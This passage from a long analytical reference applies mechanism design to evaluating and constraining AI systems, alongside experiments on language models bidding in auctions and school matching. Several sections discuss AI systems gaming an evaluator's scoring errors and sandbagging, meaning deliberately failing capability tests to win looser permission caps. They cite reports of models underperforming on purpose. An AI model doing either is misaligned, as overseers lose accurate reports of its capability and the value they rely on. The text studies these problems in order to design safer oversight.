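When the rival exaggerates, firm 1 would have done better to report 7 and lose the auction. But if the rival honestly reports a result of *r*, winning is worth (10 + *r*/2) − 1.5*r* = 10 − *r* to firm 1, and an honest report of 10 wins exactly when that is positive (ignoring ties). So as long as the rival is honest, honesty is firm 1's best choice whatever the rival's result. Economists call this an ex post equilibrium. The auction generalises the second-price auction, and *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* notes that such generalisations do not usually give bidders dominant strategies.

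Li has also proposed an "obvious" version of this equilibrium for interdependent values. As Gkatzelis and colleagues describe it, a bidder assumes that everyone else plays honestly but does not know what they have learned. Her worst outcome from honesty must be at least as good as her best outcome from deviating, across everything the others might have learned that is consistent with the play so far. She can then see that honesty is best without comparing the two case by case, provided she trusts the others to play honestly.

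Gkatzelis and colleagues build auctions that meet this standard. Each bidder watches a clock that runs through the possible test results and leaves the auction when the clock passes her own result. If results are only "high" or "low" and every bidder's result counts equally, their auction achieves on average at least a fifth of the highest value that any bidder places on the item. Finer results make the problem harder. Gkatzelis and colleagues prove that with five possible levels and a single kind of expertise, no auction in which honesty is an ex post equilibrium can guarantee more than a fifth of that value.

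The reviewer can also be seen as a player who chooses whether to accept a program. Her values are interdependent, because the program's worth to her depends on faults about which the AI system may have information that she lacks. An obvious ex post equilibrium would make her choice easy if she could assume that the system had disclosed those faults, but she is reviewing its work because she cannot assume that.

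Assuming that others are honest is reasonable in the mineral auction, because its rules make honesty each firm's best reply to honest rivals. The same assumption is reasonable here only if honesty is the system's best reply to an honest reviewer. Whether it is depends on how large the reviewer's mistakes are and which outputs they favour, since even an honest reviewer makes mistakes.

### A model of scoring error

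The model that follows, and everything derived from it, is this reference's own. Let *v*(*x*) be the true value of output *x* to the evaluator and *e*(*x*) her scoring error, so that the score is *v*(*x*) + *e*(*x*). Let *x*\* be the most valuable output that the AI system can reach. The honest strategy is to submit *x*\*, and no other output scores higher exactly when, for every reachable *x*,

*v*(*x*\*) − *v*(*x*) ≥ *e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*\*).

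Honesty remains optimal as long as the honest output's true advantage over the alternative is at least as large as the evaluator's net error in the alternative's favour. For example, if the honest program is worth 8 and the alternative 6, the evaluator's errors can favour the alternative by up to 2.

Suppose nobody knows the errors in advance, only that each lies between −ε and +ε. Honesty is dominant only if the inequality holds for every possible pattern of errors. The value gap this requires depends on how the errors on different outputs are related.

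If each output's error can vary freely, the evaluator may underrate *x*\* by ε and overrate *x* by ε at the same time. Dominance then requires *x*\* to be better by at least 2ε. Obvious dominance compares the best possible score for *x*, *v*(*x*) + ε, with the worst possible score for *x*\*, *v*(*x*\*) − ε. It requires the same gap because these two scores can occur together.

If the error is the same for every output, a stern evaluator lowers all scores equally and a lenient one raises them equally. The best output still gets the highest score, so dominance requires no gap. Obvious dominance still requires a gap of 2ε, because it compares a lenient evaluator's score for *x* with a stern evaluator's score for *x*\*, even though no single evaluator would give both scores.

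Other patterns lie in between, as when an evaluator treats similar programs similarly.

| How the errors behave | Gap needed for dominance | Gap needed for obvious dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Each output's error varies freely | 2ε | 2ε |
| Errors on any two outputs differ by at most δ | δ | 2ε |
| Independent chance errors that average zero | 0 | 2ε |
| One shift common to all outputs | 0 | 2ε |

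Here δ is at most 2ε, and each error can reach both extremes. Dominance requires no gap for random errors because it averages over them, and they do not change which output scores best on average. A consistent blind spot in the evaluator may change which output that is.

Where the two columns differ, the errors are harmless to a player who can compare case by case, and changing the procedure may make honesty obvious to other players too. The evaluator could, for instance, mark a sample program of known quality before the player submits anything. If her error shifts every score by the same amount, the player then knows that amount, and the gap needed for obvious dominance falls from 2ε to zero. The clock auction similarly gives the bidder information before she has to act.

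No such change helps when the evaluator overrates one output relative to another. A lower-value output may then have the higher score, and the player makes no mistake in submitting it. Telling the player about the errors in advance would only show it which output to choose. Honesty becomes optimal again only if the evaluator becomes more accurate or the difference in true value grows.

Obvious dominance is also easy to achieve in a useless form. If the reviewer gives every program a 5, honesty is obviously dominant, but only because it ties with every deviation. The same tie arises whenever she cannot tell two programs apart and so gives them the same score. The worse program then earns a higher reward if it takes slightly less computation to write and the reward counts that saving.

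### The same evaluator with a more capable system

Suppose that there are four possible outputs, with fixed errors.

| Output | True value | Scoring error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 6 | +1 | 7 |
| C | 3 | +7 | 10 |
| D | 12 | 0 | 12 |

A system that can reach only A and B submits A, its best output. The evaluator overrates B by 1, but A is better by 2. A more capable system that can also reach C submits C, which is gaming, since A was available. C is worse than A by 5, but the evaluator overrates it by 7. A still more capable system that can also reach D submits D, which is again honest.

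As capability grows, the value to the evaluator goes from 8 to 3 to 12. Greater capability can therefore make the result worse at any given step, but it doesn't have to. For example, a fifth output worth 2 and overrated by 11 would score 13 and displace D. The developer could not detect the drop in value from 8 to 3 by looking at the scores, which rise from 8 to 10 to 12. When a system submits its highest-scoring output, finding more outputs can never lower its score.

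The same model limits how much the evaluator can lose. Any output *x* the system submits must score at least as high as *x*\*, so its true value can fall short of *v*(*x*\*) by at most *e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*\*), which is at most 2ε. If ε stays the same while the best reachable output improves, the evaluator's worst possible result improves too. That is a demanding assumption, because a longer search may also turn up outputs with larger errors.

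A gap of 2ε is sufficient for honesty but not necessary. Errors in the example are as large as 7, so the guarantee would require D to beat every alternative by 14. D beats A by only 4, yet the system still submits D. The evaluator benefits from honest behaviour that it had no reason to count on.

### When a system can hide what it can do

An evaluator who receives A cannot tell whether the system could have produced D. If only the score matters, the system has no reason to hold D back, since D scores higher. But AI companies also use evaluation results to decide what a system may do once deployed. If a high score brings tighter restrictions, a system may do better by deliberately scoring low, which is known as sandbagging. In that case, Li's premise that the game is the whole interaction fails.

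In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a preliminary paper from September 2026, Bergemann, Koh and Morris model the AI system being scored as a player with a hidden "type", which covers what the system can do, what it wants, what it believes and what it can find out. They assume that a more capable system can imitate a weaker one by failing a test on purpose, but that a weaker system cannot pass a test that is beyond it.

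Some evidence suggests that AI systems withhold ability. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models did worse on purpose after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of a capability. They add that this can happen even if a system doesn't understand its situation. If developers retrain the systems they catch misbehaving and keep the others, the remaining systems may be those that misbehave only when nobody is checking.

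The other half of the assumption, that nobody can fake capability, depends on accurate scoring. In the example above, a system whose best output is worth 8 can score 10 by submitting C. Under the error model (again, this reference's own derivation), if errors never exceed ε, a score of *s* still proves that the system can produce an output worth at least *s* − ε. With errors of up to 7, a score of 10 proves only that it can produce something worth at least 3.

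In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, Tian (2026) distinguishes verification, which limits the claims a system can substantiate, from monitoring, which produces evidence about its state or behaviour. The same evaluation can serve either purpose. A faked test result undermines verification, but a developer may still be able to monitor the system through logs of what it did. Tian also extends the single-round model of Bergemann and colleagues to repeated interactions, in which a report can change later permissions.

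#### Honest reports and obedient actions

Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of the revelation principle, a standard result that lets economists study only mechanisms with honest reporting. In their version, the system reports its type, the designer recommends a plan of action, and the system then learns more about the task and acts. If some mechanism can achieve a result in equilibrium, so can one in which the system reports honestly and follows the recommendation.

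To prove this, they take any mechanism and have the designer play the system's part in it. The system reports a type, and the designer works out what that type would have done and recommends it. If the system could gain by lying about its type, it could also have gained in the original mechanism by copying the behaviour of the type it claimed. This step relies on one-sided imitation, because a system that can claim a weaker type can also send any message that type could send.

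The designer has to deter lying and disobedience in combination. For example, a system might claim that it cannot use a network, receive light supervision as a result, and then use the network. A rule that deters obedient systems from lying and honest systems from disobeying might still fail to deter a system from doing both.

The result is weaker than obvious strategy-proofness, because honesty only has to be best on average, given the system's own beliefs, and the system has to be able to work that out. The evaluator's limits also remain, because a reward can depend only on what she can measure, as Bergemann and colleagues point out. Rewards achieve nothing if she can measure neither the system's action nor the circumstances that made it right or wrong, but they can achieve the ideal outcome if she can measure both exactly.

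#### Sandbagging and permission limits

In their model of sandbagging, a designer uses capability tests to decide how much a system may do. Suppose the system edits software, and the extent of an edit ranges from 0 to 1. Each job calls for an edit of extent θ, drawn uniformly from that range. The system can see θ but prefers an edit of extent θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Its capability *c* is the most extensive edit it can make. The designer's loss is the squared distance between the actual edit and θ. She can only cap the edit's extent, and the cap may depend on the capability the system demonstrates.

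If she knew *c* and *b*, she would set the cap at 1 − *b*, or at *c* if that is lower. A cap of *k* takes effect on jobs where θ exceeds *k* − *b*. On the smallest of these jobs, the capped edit is too extensive by *b*, and on the largest it falls short by 1 − *k*. These errors are equal when *k* = 1 − *b*. For a system with a bias of 0.3, she would set the cap at 0.7, unless *c* is lower.

The designer does not know *c*, but the system can demonstrate any capability up to its own. The system will demonstrate its full capability only if doing so never leads to a tighter cap. Whether the ideal caps meet this condition depends on how bias changes with capability. For example, suppose the system is equally likely to have a capability of 0.8 or 1.

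| | Weaker system | Stronger system | If the stronger system poses as the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias falls with capability | bias 0.3, ideal cap 0.7 | bias 0.1, ideal cap 0.9 | its cap tightens from 0.9 to 0.7 |
| Bias rises with capability | bias 0.1, ideal cap 0.8 | bias 0.3, ideal cap 0.7 | its cap loosens from 0.7 to 0.8 |

When more capable systems are less biased, the designer does as well as she would with full information. The stronger system has no incentive to pose as the weaker one. The weaker system would benefit from the stronger system's looser cap, but it cannot pass the test required to get it.

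Testing does not help the designer when bias rises with capability. The stronger system would fail the test on purpose to get the weaker system's looser cap, so the designer cannot give each system its ideal cap. Her best option in the example is to give both systems a cap of about 0.78, which is too tight for the weaker system and too loose for the stronger, and she could set that cap without a test. Bergemann and colleagues prove more generally that, for a continuous range of capabilities, testing never improves on the best common cap if bias rises throughout the range.

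Bias might also be highest in systems of middling capability. In that case, the best policy gives a range of systems the same cap and loosens it only for those that demonstrate very high capability.

#### What rewards can do that permissions cannot

The futility result depends on the designer having only permissions to offer. For cases where she can also set rewards, Bergemann and colleagues give a test of which behaviour she can bring about. Consider two equally capable systems, 1 and 2, that differ in what they want, and let *G*₁(2) be the value to system 1 of the treatment meant for system 2. The treatment includes the rewards that make each system follow its recommendation. Honest reporting requires

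[*G*₁(1) − *G*₁(2)] + [*G*₂(2) − *G*₂(1)] ≥ 0.

If the sum is negative, the two systems would gain in total from swapping treatments. A bonus attached to either treatment attracts both systems equally, so no bonuses can keep both honest. The full test applies the same condition to every closed chain of systems in which each can pose as the next.

A closed chain cannot contain systems of different capability, because somewhere in the chain a weaker system would have to pose as a stronger one, which it cannot do. A designer with unrestricted rewards can therefore always induce honesty about capability alone. She adds a bonus for demonstrating more capability, large enough to outweigh the looser cap, and no weaker system can claim it. A developer may have this option if she controls a system's training reward, but not if she only decides what a finished system may do. Scoring errors weaken the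 remedy, because a weaker system that can fake the test can also collect the bonus.

Preferences are harder to elicit than capability, because a system can claim any preference. Bergemann and colleagues study a case in which every system can take every action and only its bias is unknown. With permissions alone, and if the biases are not too large, a single cap does at least as well as any menu that depends on the system's reports. The best cap is 1 − √(*m*² + *s*²), where *m* is the average bias and *s*² is its variance. For biases of 0.1 and 0.3 with equal odds, this is again about 0.78. Bergemann and colleagues also show that with richer instruments, even a weak and biased monitor could secure the ideal outcome by choosing from a suitable menu of rewards.

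A cap is easier for a limited evaluator to apply than a quality score, since she only has to detect whether the system exceeded it. But to choose the cap well, the designer has to know how bias varies with capability, and Bergemann and colleagues assume that she does. A capability test cannot provide that knowledge, because it does not measure bias.

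## Whether AI systems need rules with an obvious best strategy

An AI system can be far better than its evaluator at a task and still be bad at working out which strategy serves it best. A developer who made honesty the best strategy might then gain little, because the system might not recognise that it is best. Such a system would need rules that make the best strategy obvious, as a rising-clock auction does for human bidders. Researchers have tested whether language models need such rules by having the models take part in auctions and school matching.

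### Sealed bids and clocks

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran three-bidder auctions among copies of the same language model. They told each copy its own value for the item and instructed it to maximise its expected profit. They measured error as the average distance between the actual bid and the theoretically best one, as a percentage of the average best bid.

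When the bidders' values were correlated, GPT-4o's error was 10.7 percent in the sealed-bid second-price auction and 0.8 percent in the ascending clock auction. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 9.6 to 5.7 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 8.0 to 1.3 percent, though each of those clock figures comes from only 46 bids. Llama-3-8B, a small model, had an error of more than 50 percent with sealed bids. People mostly bid too high in these auctions and most of the models bid too low, so the clock helps with both overbidding and underbidding.

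*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) repeated the comparison with independent values. Each of three bidders had a whole-dollar value from $0 to $49, with all amounts equally likely. The clock price rose in 50-cent steps, and bidders did not learn when a rival quit. The table gives the average of bid minus value, so a negative number means the model bid too low.

| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
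|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

High and low bids cancel out in an average like this. Claude's sealed bids were close to its value on average, but individual bids typically missed it by about $2 in either direction. Some models' sealed bids missed by $10 to $20, and errors of that size largely disappeared in the clock auction.

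Each bidder also wrote a short plan before acting. In the sealed-bid auction, the most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which is sensible when the winner pays her own bid but a mistake in a second-price auction. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value about equally often under each payment rule, in 66 percent of first-price auctions, 68 percent of second-price auctions and 60 percent of third-price auctions. Its bids averaged between 82 and 88 percent of its value in all three, although the equilibrium bid in a third-price auction with three bidders is twice the bidder's value. Li's first theorem concerns a player who cannot tell a second-price auction from a third-price one. GPT-4o bid like such a player, but a fixed habit of bidding low would produce the same pattern.

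### Explaining the rules instead of changing them

Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed-bid format and added or changed a few sentences in the instructions. Here the error is the average absolute difference between bid and value, pooled over the four models.

| Change to the instructions | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| States that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
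| Lays out what happens if you win and if you lose | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Asks for the worst case of each possible bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |

The first two changes gave the models a useful fact, since the second also pointed out that the bid does not set the winner's payment. The other two only asked the models to think more. Asking them to consider the worst case was unlikely to correct low bidding, because every bid up to the bidder's value has the same worst case, a gain of zero. Asking them to think about rivals made all four models bid worse, and such thinking is unnecessary when one strategy is best whatever rivals do.

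The evidence for the two improvements is fairly good but not conclusive. Each passes a conventional significance test on its own, but neither is significant at the 5 percent level after Zhu and colleagues correct for the twenty changes they tried. Neither passes a stricter check that treats each model as a single observation. About 40 percent of the plans were exact duplicates, so the samples contain less information than their size suggests.

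The models' explanations were a poor guide to whether a change had worked. None of the 600 plans written after the plain safety statement repeated its point, yet the bids improved. Asking for worst cases raised the share of plans that mentioned them from 2 to 43 percent but had no detectable effect on the pooled bids. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend judging such changes by the choices the models then make. They add that the plans are short statements and do not reveal the computation behind a bid.

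As with human bidders, the clock auction's success with language models need not be due to obvious strategy-proofness. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) attributes part of the improvement in human bidding to easier comparisons between neighbouring bids. With language models, Shah and colleagues kept the sealed-bid auction but described a bid as the price at which the bidder would leave an imaginary clock auction. This cut GPT-4o's error from 11.8 to 6.2 percent and Claude's from 8.1 to 7.1 percent, but raised Gemini's from 5.0 to 9.3 percent. At least for GPT-4o, then, changing only the description brought a large improvement.

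### Matching students to schools

In the second experiment by Zhu and colleagues, language models played four students applying to four schools with one seat each. The procedure was deferred acceptance, which has an OSP version if the schools' priorities contain no cycle in which one school ranks student *a* above *b* and *b* above *c* while another ranks *c* above *a*. Zhu and colleagues avoided such cycles by having every school rank students A and B above students C and D.

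In the ordinary version, each student submitted a complete ranking. The instructions listed the student's true preferences, so the honest strategy was to copy them. The instructions also identified the schools most applicants favoured, but this information should make no difference. The error is the share of the six pairs of schools that a student put in the wrong order.

In the OSP version, the procedure asked one student at a time whether a particular school was her favourite among those still available. If she said yes, she got that school and left the procedure. If she said no, the procedure moved on to another question. Sometimes a student could choose freely from the remaining schools.

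| Model | Full ranking: pairs in the wrong order | Full ranking, with the possible outcomes laid out | Step-by-step questions: wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.8% | 2.0% | 16 of 194 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.6% | 2.8% | 0 of 179 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0 of 188 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.6% | 1.4% | 3 of 210 |

A plain safety statement, that a rejection only redirects an application and never eliminates it, worked even better than laying out the outcomes. It cut the average error in full rankings from 4.2 to 0.2 percent. Prompting students to plan ahead by asking which school they would try after a first rejection raised the average error to 7.8 percent, with most of the increase in GPT-4o and Gemma.

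The last column of the table uses a different unit from the other two, so we cannot tell from it whether the OSP version reduced mistakes. An earlier draft, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents*, reported near-perfect play in the OSP version. Its score was the number of pairs in the wrong order in a ranking reconstructed from each student's answers. Suppose a student likes school *w* best but says yes when asked about *y*. She is matched to *y* at once, so the record contains only one school and the score is a perfect zero. In the later version, Zhu and colleagues checked each decision separately and found the errors in the table, including an 8.2 percent error rate for Claude.

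Thirteen of Claude's sixteen errors were refusals of its favourite school. The instructions may have encouraged these refusals by stating that a refused school would remain available, when another student could take it before the next question. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this wording overstated what the procedure guaranteed.

### More capable models

Zhu and colleagues chose models that could follow the rules but still made enough mistakes to study, so we cannot infer from their main results how often stronger systems need help. In an appendix, they ran the auctions with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the standard sealed-bid rules, the pooled error was $0.03, compared with $3.20 for the older models. The safety statement, the list of outcomes and the clock-like descriptions did not change the error, because it was already close to zero.

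A proof that honest bidding is dominant was the main content of 55 percent of GPT-5's plans and 43 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's, but of no more than 1.2 percent of any older model's. Shah and colleagues saw something similar with GPT-5 mini. In the clock auctions, it stated the dominant strategy outright and never completed the step-by-step procedure, so there were no clock bids to compare. Its error in the sealed-bid second-price auction with independent values was 0.2 percent.

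One exception was a rewording of the rules that told bidders the "price to win" was the highest bid by any other player, and that a bidder who beat this price would win and pay it. This is the second-price rule without the words "second-highest". Claude Sonnet 5 had bid its exact value under the standard wording, but its average error rose to $8.70 under this one. In many of its plans, it derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, in which each of *n* bidders bids (*n* − 1)/*n* of her value. With three bidders and an average value of $24.50, that formula gives bids about $8.20 too low on average, close to the error Zhu and colleagues measured. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

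Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned competently but about the wrong auction, so it was wrong about which outcomes could follow its bids. A winner who bids $12 always pays $12 in a first-price auction but may pay less in a second-price one. Obvious strategy-proofness addresses a different weakness, because the player in Li's theorem knows which outcomes may follow each of her actions. The clock auction also did not fully protect the model from the effects of wording. Its exit prices differed from its value by an average of $0.49, about one step of the clock, under one set of clock instructions, but by $2.12 under another set written for correlated values.

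The near-perfect baseline may also partly reflect memorisation. In their earlier draft, Zhu and colleagues predicted that leading models would soon master these auctions because the dominant strategy is textbook material. A model trained on that material can give the right answer without being able to work it out for an unfamiliar mechanism. GPT-5 mini still made substantial errors in auctions where the item had the same unknown value for everyone and each bidder saw only a noisy estimate of it. Those auctions require harder reasoning than recognising a dominant strategy, because honest bidding is not dominant in them. GPT-5 mini departed from the theoretical benchmark by 14.8 percent under second-price rules and 30.2 percent under first-price rules.

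Newer models can also misreport in strategy-proof matching when they answer without extended reasoning. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, with its reasoning setting at "none", and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five participants on each side. Everyone knew everyone else's preferences, which makes profitable lies easiest to find. In deferred acceptance, the models reported truthfully substantially more often than people, 45 to 55 percent of whom did so in a comparable experiment.

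However, strategy-proofness did not reliably predict which procedures would elicit honesty. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof, but it did not always produce more honest reports than a variant of deferred acceptance that is not strategy-proof. In some job-market settings, top trading cycles led to an efficient outcome in fewer than half the trials. Honest reports would have made every outcome efficient, so at least one participant must have misreported in more than half the trials. When participants submitted lists and a computer chose for them in random order, at least 99 percent of outcomes were efficient in every setting.

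That contrast fits the theory, since taking turns has an OSP version and top trading cycles generally does not. But it is only suggestive, because an outcome can be efficient even if some lists were not truthful.

Extended reasoning does not guarantee a good choice, at least in small models. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tested six small open reasoning models in auctions where the winner pays her own bid. The models often failed to choose the best bid on a menu, even when the values they had just written down ranked it first. These auctions are not strategy-proof, but the same mistake could lead a model to play badly in one that is.

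### An auction without a fallible scorer

These experiments can show whether a system recognises a safe honest strategy when it has one, and capable models in familiar auctions usually do. A developer who has made a scoring procedure strategy-proof for such a system therefore has little reason to take on the extra burden of making it obviously strategy-proof. Testing several wordings of the rules would be more useful, because misreading them can cause larger losses than the older models' ordinary mistakes did.

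The experiments cannot show whether a system would be honest with a limited evaluator. A program computed every auction price and school assignment from the bids and rankings. In the error model above, every output therefore had a scoring error of zero, so the AI systems had no overrated outputs to find. Reporting honestly was also easy because the instructions gave each bidder its value and each student its preferences. By contrast, a system that writes software has to search for its best program, and it may not find it even if it tries honestly.

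An evaluator can be unsafe even if the model it scores does poorly in auctions. The bidders followed written instructions, and nobody trained them on their profits. Shah and colleagues showed some models the results of earlier auctions and found no meaningful learning, but they only added those results to the instructions, without updating the models. Training on a reviewer's scores, by contrast, changes the model itself. If the reviewer overrates a certain kind of faulty program, training can make such programs more common even if the system could never have worked out that they would score well.

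## Complexity and secrecy as protection against gaming

A designer who cannot correct an evaluator's errors might try to stop the system from finding outputs that the evaluator overrates. She could write rules too intricate to understand, choose rules that take too much computation to manipulate, or keep the rules secret. Economists and computer scientists have studied all three approaches, mostly with human manipulators in mind. Each approach relies on a limit to what the manipulator can do, so its value depends on whether a more capable manipulator has the same limit.

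### A test that misleads the people it should reject

In Glazer and Rubinstein (2012), in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, a committee wants to hire people with consistent preferences. It asks each candidate to compare three plans, *a*, *b* and *c*, two at a time. Consistent answers form a ranking, while cyclical answers go round in a loop (*a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, *c* over *a*). The committee cannot check whether candidates are telling the truth, and it has to publish its conditions for passing:

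1. If you prefer *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, you must prefer *a* to *c*.
2. If you prefer *c* to *b* and *b* to *a*, you must prefer *c* to *a*.
3. If you prefer *a* to *b* and *a* to *c*, you must prefer *c* to *b*.
4. If you prefer *c* to *a* and *c* to *b*, you must prefer *a* to *b*.

Anyone who solved this as a puzzle would pass, whatever her real preferences. Glazer and Rubinstein assume that candidates search in a more limited way. A candidate first checks her true answers. If they break a condition, she changes the one answer that this condition requires her to change, and checks again. If the new answers also break a condition, she goes back to her true answers and tries the next condition they break. When she runs out of conditions, she gives her true answers and fails.

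Alice ranks the plans *a*, *c*, *b* and passes honestly. Bob ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, which breaks condition 3. To meet it, he has to claim that he prefers *c* to *b*, so he reports Alice's ranking and passes. Carol has cyclical preferences, which break only condition 1. To meet it, she has to claim that she prefers *a* to *c*, but this gives her Bob's ranking, which breaks condition 3, so she gives up. Everyone with a consistent ranking passes, though some have to lie, and everyone with cyclical preferences fails.

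Carol fails only because she returns to the truth after one unsuccessful lie. If she kept revising from that lie instead, condition 3 would lead her to Alice's ranking, as it led Bob. No other list of conditions would stop her, because Glazer and Rubinstein prove that a test can withstand candidates who keep revising only if some list lets every deserving candidate pass honestly, and no list does that for this test.

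Some tests do withstand repeated revision. Suppose the committee asks people whether their attitude to each of three scenarios is positive or negative, and wants those who have the same attitude to all three. It arranges the scenarios in a circle and announces that, for each scenario, if the answers to the next two differ, the answer to that scenario must match the second of them.

| Current answers | Change that the conditions require | New answers |
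|---|---|---|
| + − − | second answer to + | + + − |
| + + − | first answer to − | − + − |
| − + − | third answer to + | − + + |
| − + + | second answer to − | − − + |
| − − + | first answer to + | + − + |
| + − + | third answer to − | + − − |

The last row leads back to the first. Glazer and Rubinstein call this a "circle of lies", and a candidate who follows the conditions can go round it forever. But there are only eight possible sets of answers, so a candidate who ignores the guidance and tries them all will find that either three pluses or three minuses will pass. Even with twenty questions, a computer could quickly check all of the roughly one million sets.

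The model assumes that people build their lies by adjusting the truth, which fails for a stronger searcher. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (Rubinstein, 2021) presents the same model and warns that separating the candidates would be impossible without that assumption, and that fully rational candidates could all game the test.

People seem to lie in roughly this way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked people who had taken a game theory course three questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred cheesecake or chocolate cake. The participants then saw six conditions and answered again, this time to qualify for a $100 lottery, knowing that nobody could check their answers. Two of the eight possible sets of answers qualified. The table shows the share of participants who qualified under three lists of conditions.

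| List | True answers qualify | Conditions guide them to a lie that qualifies | Conditions guide them to no such lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 54% | 36% |
| Second | 88% | 63% | 45% |
| Third | 81% | (no such participants) | 34% |

The conditions made lying slower and less reliable but did not prevent it. Between 34 and 45 percent of the people the test was meant to stop, shown in the last column, qualified anyway. Random guessing would have got 25 percent through. Under the first list, those who succeeded took a median of 317 seconds, compared with 125 seconds for people whose true answers qualified.

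### Questions with no visible pattern

A designer can also hide the conditions for acceptance and let respondents see only patterns in previously accepted responses. *Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014) describes an examiner who wants scholars interested in at least two of law, economics and history. If she asks about each field directly, she accepts anyone who says yes to at least two. A dishonest respondent may notice that every accepted respondent who said no to one field said yes to the other two, and he can pass every time by following that pattern.

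Suppose she asks instead whether he knows three particular books, one on law and economics, one on law and history, and one on economic history. In the model, a scholar knows a book exactly when both of its fields interest him. The examiner accepts either three yeses or exactly one. No answer can be inferred from just one other, so a respondent who can only relate answers in pairs has to guess, and he passes half the time. Any two answers together determine the third, so a respondent who can relate all three always passes.

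Glazer and Rubinstein describe a respondent by *d*, the largest number of answers he can relate to one further answer. He finds every pattern of that size in the accepted responses, then picks at random from the responses that fit those patterns. If *n* kinds of people deserve to pass, and the examiner finds *L* questions for which he can find no pattern in the accepted responses, his chance of success is at most *n*/2^*L*. With ten deserving kinds and twenty questions, that is about 1 in 105,000. For any fixed *d*, the number of such questions the examiner can find grows exponentially with *n*, so his chance of success falls extremely fast as *n* increases.

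But if *d* reaches *n* − 1, he always succeeds. The examiner accepts at most *n* different responses, and it takes at most *n* − 1 well-chosen questions to tell them apart. The answers to those questions determine all the others. With ten deserving kinds of people, a respondent who can relate nine answers to a tenth will pass whether the questionnaire has twenty questions or thousands. Adding a question can even help him. In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, it raises a cheat's chances from 3/4 to 4/5.

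A capable AI system might not need to find such large patterns, because two other assumptions could fail first. The model assumes that the respondent cannot infer from the examiner's questions what she wants, but a language model with information about the three books could infer that she is looking for scholars who combine fields. The model also assumes that he cannot copy any response she accepted, but a system trained on a reviewer's scores routinely copies approved outputs.

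### Contracts that readers cannot piece together

In *A Model of Complex Contracts* (Jakobsen 2018), the designer publishes the whole rule but splits it into clauses. The reader can combine up to *K* clauses at a time, and afterwards he remembers only which outcomes are still possible for each action. Jakobsen compares him to a Sudoku player who understands every rule but gets stuck when the next square requires combining too many of them. The reader assumes the worst about anything he has not worked out, so the designer can steer him by writing clauses that leave particular outcomes uncertain.

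Suppose the reader can make any of three reports. Each clause lists three possible outcomes for the first report, two for the second and four for the third. That leaves 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 possible rules, and each of the contract's 23 clauses also excludes one wrong rule. To exclude an outcome for the third report, he has to combine six clauses, because six rules assign that outcome. Excluding an outcome for either of the other reports takes more clauses. A reader who can combine only five clauses therefore learns no more than he would from one, while a reader who can combine six can identify the third report's outcome, which leaves few enough rules that he can then work out the other two outcomes.

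This protection works fully up to a threshold of reader ability and fails completely above it. Jakobsen proves that no other contract would work above the threshold either, unless the designer adds more actions. By his formula, adding a fourth report with four possible outcomes would raise the threshold in this example from 6 to 24 and lengthen the contract from 23 clauses to 95.

The scheme depends on the reader forgetting what he learns. Jakobsen points out that someone who remembered everything he learned could solve any puzzle, however few clauses he combined at once. An AI system that can write notes could go through the 95 clauses one at a time, crossing out a rule at each, until only one rule was left.

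Complexity can still hide an opportunity from people for a long time. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) describes a warehouse that paid bonuses for working faster than a target and used workers' current speed to set later targets. Working fast therefore made future bonuses harder to earn, and Abeler and colleagues estimate that a fully rational worker would have slowed down by at least 5.5 percent. In an experiment with 1,294 new hires, those under this scheme slowed down by 0.1 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a second experiment, with 1,447 workers over ten months, the slowdown was 1.0 percent. Workers did respond to money, since output rose by 12.5 percent when the firm introduced bonuses with fixed targets.

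Abeler and colleagues then gave workers from the same warehouse an online task. When asked for the best strategy, 19 percent mentioned the effect on future targets under the complex scheme, compared with 44 percent under a simpler version. People who scored higher on a short test of reflective reasoning responded more strongly to the incentive under both schemes. So even within the ordinary range of human ability, the complex scheme offered less protection against better reasoners.

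### A complex rule that does not depend on confusion

A designer can sometimes gain from complex rules without relying on participants to stay confused. *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?* (Li and Dworczak, 2024) gives the example of a platform on which two traders can each buy or sell one unit of an asset. The asset is worth 0 or 2/3 to trader A and 1/3 or 1 to trader B. Both values are low with probability 2/5 and both high with probability 2/5. If they trade, the buyer pays the platform a fee of 1/3 on top of the price.

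Under the best OSP mechanism, the platform asks A whether she will sell at a price of 0. If she refuses, it asks B whether he will sell at 1/3, and if he also refuses, there is no trade. Both refuse when both values are high, so trade happens with probability 3/5, and the platform's expected profit is 1/5.

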